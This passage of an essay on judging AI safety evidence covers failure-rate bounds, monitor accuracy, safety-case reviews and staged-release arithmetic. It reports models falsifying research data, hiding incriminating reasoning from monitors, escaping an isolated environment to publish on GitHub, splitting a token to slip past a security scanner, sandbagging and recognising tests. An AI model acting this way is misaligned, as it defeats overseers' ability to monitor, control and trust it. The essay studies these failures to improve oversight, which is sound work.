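| o4-mini: misgrading | 0 | 2,800 | 0% | 0.11% |
| Astra: trying to get round an automated review | 0 | no number in the text | 0.0% | unknown |
| Astra: severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.083% |
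| Astra: acting on a broader misaligned plan, same tasks | 0 | 54,218 | 0% | 0.006% |
| Astra: falsifying research data (Apollo) | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Astra: the same, after an explanation of the harm | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 0.015% |
| Astra: attacking systems that the task put off limits (UK institute) | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The automated review test measures how Astra responds when a second model blocks one of its commands. OpenAI reports that Astra exploited a gap in the review in 0.0% of runs, but doesn't give the number of runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 0.3% of its runs, which implies at least 286 runs, because one in 285 would round to 0.4%. If OpenAI ran Astra as often, the upper bound on Astra's rate is at most about 1%. With 10,000 runs, it would be 0.03%. The reported 0.0% is consistent with either number of runs. It is also a rate per blocked command,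 so forecasting failures in deployment would require knowing how often the review blocks commands.

OpenAI warns that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere, and it expanded its warnings six days after publishing the card.

Even a full count can mislead if the monitor's accuracy varies between models. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73 on the same coding tasks, which suggests that Astra misbehaves about half as often. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 45% of Astra's, the corrected counts would be 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra. The gap in catch rates may be much smaller in ordinary work, since most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests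 that pushed it to do so. Still, the two counts alone aren't enough to tell whether Astra misbehaves less often than Sol.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it rates unknown, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments. From two of them it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether four moderate arguments add up to a strong one depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the rating for misalignment risk has moved from "very low" to "low" since February. The ratings alone don't show whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

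### Should confidence be a number?

*Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, treats confidence in a safety case as a probability. Reviewers break the argument into parts, search for *defeaters* (reasons why a part might be wrong) and estimate their confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, reviewers can multiply these estimates to get their confidence in the whole argument. Even if they aren't, reviewers can add up their doubts about each part and subtract the total from 100% to get a lower limit on that confidence.

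Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to seven parts of an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. With 90% confidence in each part, multiplying gives 48% confidence in the conclusion, and adding the doubts leaves 30%. A full safety case has many more parts. If it had 70, a reviewer would need more than 99.9% confidence in each to reach the same 95%. Separate arguments for the same claim raise confidence. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is.

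The numbers have to come from somebody's judgement. In a Delphi study, experts make separate estimates, then revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models to make the process repeatable. This can make estimates more consistent, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

Stephen Barrett, the first author of that study, later led a review whose six reviewers chose not to give numbers. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), they spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini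 lacks at least one of these. DeepMind's evidence is that Gemini did poorly on tests of the two abilities.

The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini doesn't show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in deployment. They used words like "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. They also didn't estimate confidence in the whole case, because it had unresolved defeaters. One was that DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

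The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident involved concealment. The reviewers define severe harm as at least $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths. Only the CrowdStrike accident, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, meets that definition, but one case is enough to refute a claim that ordinary oversight always prevents such harm.

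Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits of either kind. The field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that people can develop standards without relying on private judgement.

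A board that approves a release is judging that the remaining doubt is small enough, even if it never puts a number on that doubt. If the board can't estimate the probability of a flaw, it can calculate how probable the flaw would have to be to change the decision, then ask reviewers whether the actual probability is higher or lower.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"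 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The two judgements are compatible. A report that would look much the same whether the risk was low or high should barely change a reader's estimate of that risk, as with the Space Shuttle's 24 safe flights. A best guess based on a model's limited abilities is also likely to go out of date soon, because developers are working to remove those limits. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that a safety case state which observations would make it invalid.

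Reviewers' conclusions also depend on what they can see. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples withheld from the public, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave much wider access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

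### What the reader needs to know

Suppose the evaluator in the running example wants the board to be able to recalculate the result. A short table would be enough.

| Item | Entry in the report | What the board can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Count | No failures in 10,000 runs | Calculate the bound, or an expected rate under its own prior |
| Trial and failure | One request; any answer that staff would have to correct | Forecast failures for the planned million uses |
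| Sampling | One run on each of 10,000 requests drawn at random from last month's | Judge whether the runs are independent and typical of real use |
| Judge's errors | The judge caught 45 of 50 planted failures | Correct the bound for missed failures |
| Changes to the system | None since the first run | Decide how many runs still count |
| Past forecasts | 5 of the last 20 declared rates were less than half the observed rate | Judge how likely a flaw in the method is |

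The judge caught 45 of the 50 planted failures, but with so small a sample, its true detection rate could be as low as 80% at 95% confidence. Dividing the 0.03% bound by 0.8 gives a corrected bound of 0.0375%. Either of the two 95% limits might be wrong, so the evaluator can claim only 90% confidence in the result. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones. If the developer had added a search tool after 6,000 runs, only the last 4,000 would have tested the current system, and the corrected bound would be 0.094%.

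The evaluator should also describe how people looked for failures after the tests, so that readers can see what the search could miss. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were gathering material for METR when they found the transcripts that the first search for break-ins had missed. In the later search of 481 million transcripts, Claude read only the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so the search would miss a break-in without such signs.

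Past errors matter because they show how often the method fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered it had left the filters off in those chats. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this raised the real-world risk, but it changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

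Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. When they do withhold them, Barrett and colleagues recommend disclosing that further evidence exists, explaining its role in the argument and, where possible, showing it to trusted reviewers.

### Full release, more testing or staged release

Now suppose each of the million planned uses is worth $1 and each nuisance failure costs $8,000 to fix. The release is worthwhile if the failure rate is below 1 in 8,000. Under a uniform prior, the expected rate after 10,000 clean trials is about 1 in 10,000. The board can expect benefits of $1 million and losses of about $800,000, for a net gain of about $200,000.

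It could instead pay $10,000 for another 10,000 trials, or release the system for 10,000 uses and then pause. Under either plan, it would go ahead with the release if it saw at most one failure, and stop if it saw two or more. The chance of going ahead is about 75%.

All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they don't, and that one real use in 100 would then fail. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but 10,000 real uses would produce about 100 failures. The table shows the expected gain from each plan.

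| Plan | If the tests resemble real use | With a 5% chance that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $200,000 | −$3.76 million |
| Run 10,000 more tests, then decide | $340,000 | −$2.64 million |
| Allow 10,000 uses, then decide | $349,000 | $292,000 |

When the tests are sound, more testing and staged release are almost equally good. The main difference between them comes from the possibility that the tests are unsound. Releasing to everyone is worthwhile only if the chance of unsound tests is below about 0.25%, while staged release is worthwhile up to about 31%. The board therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance is 2% or 10%, and reviewers who can't defend an exact figure may still agree that it lies between the two thresholds.

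A second pause after 100,000 uses would raise the value of the staged plan from $349,000 to about $402,000 if the tests are sound. It would also make continuing worthwhile after two failures in the first 10,000 uses, because the board would have another chance to stop.

### How a staged release builds evidence

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out the mathematics of this approach for self-driving cars. They described it as "bootstrapping" confidence, meaning that safe operation on a small scale provides grounds for operation on a larger one.

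A calculation with a partial prior shows how it works. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that the system is so reliable that a million uses would almost certainly produce no failure, and claims to know nothing about the other 10%. If an unreliable system fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *m* more clean uses after *n* clean ones is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The evaluator uses whichever *p* makes this lowest. After 10,000 clean trials, the results are as follows.

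| Further uses | Lowest chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% |
| 100,000 | 92.7% |
| 1 million | 90.5% |

These figures depend only on the ratio of new uses to clean ones so far. After 20,000 clean uses, the chance of another 20,000 is again at least 97.4%, so a developer can keep doubling the record without lowering the guaranteed chance that the next stage will be clean. The first trial has no earlier record, so its guarantee is just the initial 90% belief, which needs its own evidence, particularly for a neural network.

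A staged release limits how many failures follow the first one before somebody can react, but it doesn't make a first failure less likely if the developer goes on to complete all million uses. People must notice failures quickly. At 10,000 uses a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for a month could affect 300,000 uses. The early users must also resemble the later ones. OpenAI cautions that its simulated coding results, which come from its own staff's work, do not directly measure safety outside the company.

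OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release that exposed faults earlier tests had missed. The model could work alone for very long periods. On one task, it was told to post some results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and published them on GitHub, because the benchmark's instructions said to. On another task, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

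OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When staff replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over several weeks.

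OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions in those weeks, so a reader can't calculate a bound. The episode also shows that a small release can have lasting effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but at least six later record-breaking entries to the same competition cited it.

Outside reviewers also treat uneventful deployment as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and indicated that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on how many uses could have led to an incident and whether anyone would have noticed one.

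### After the first failure

Suppose the board thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are unsound and chooses the staged plan, and the system fails for the first time on the 50th use. If the tests are sound, the chance of the first failure coming on exactly that use is about 1 in 10,000. If they are unsound and the failure rate is 1 in 100, the chance is about 1 in 160. The failure raises the probability that the tests are unsound from 5% to 76%, so the board should stop.

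If the first failure comes on the 4,000th use instead, the board can practically rule out a rate of 1 in 100, since such a system would almost certainly have failed sooner. The record is now one failure in 14,000 trials. Under the uniform prior, the failure doubles the expected rate from 0.7 to 1.4 in 10,000, above the break-even rate of 1.25 in 10,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, the expected rate triples to 1.1 in 10,000, which is still below break-even.

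Under the uniform prior, the board should finish the first stage even though the expected failure rate exceeds the break-even rate. The remaining 6,000 uses will lose about $860 on average, but there is a 49% chance that they produce no more failures, in which case the other 990,000 uses would be worth about $198,000. A 49% chance of $198,000 is worth about $97,000, far more than the expected loss.

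This calculation assumes that the system stays the same, since a repair would restart the record. Rerunning the failed request and similar ones can show whether a repair worked, but provides little evidence about new faults. The board also needs to know what happened in the failure, because nearly deleting a customer's records deserves more attention than misspelling a name, even though each counts as one failure.

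### Failures that no trial can count

The calculation so far covers only nuisance failures. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, a chance of catastrophe above about 1 in 34,000 over the whole release would eliminate the staged plan's expected gain of $292,000. The 10,000 clean trials are far too few to show that the chance is that low, and stopping after the first catastrophe would be too late. Staging helps with catastrophes only if milder failures of the same kind are likely to come first.

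Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* discusses misaligned behaviour that spreads from one running copy of a model to others during deployment. Testing one copy at a time can't reveal this spread, just as it can't reveal copies failing together. Redwood found that several developers' reports didn't mention it. Anthropic had analysed it for an earlier model, and Redwood thought the analysis was largely good, but Anthropic didn't refer to it in the overall risk assessment.

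Evaluation awareness is a different problem, which more testing may not solve. Suppose that before testing, a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is unsafe but will behave well in every test. After ten million clean trials, the reviewer should still put that chance at about 1%. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long it reasoned, so Apollo didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. A limited release is more realistic than a test, but a system that can recognise tests may recognise that too.

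For catastrophes, the board has to rely on an argument that the system can't cause one or that something would stop it. If reviewers are 95% confident in that argument, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe when the argument is wrong is below about 1 in 1,700. The board can lower that chance without deciding whether the argument is right, for example by denying the system access to anything that can change millions of computers at once, as CrowdStrike's update did.
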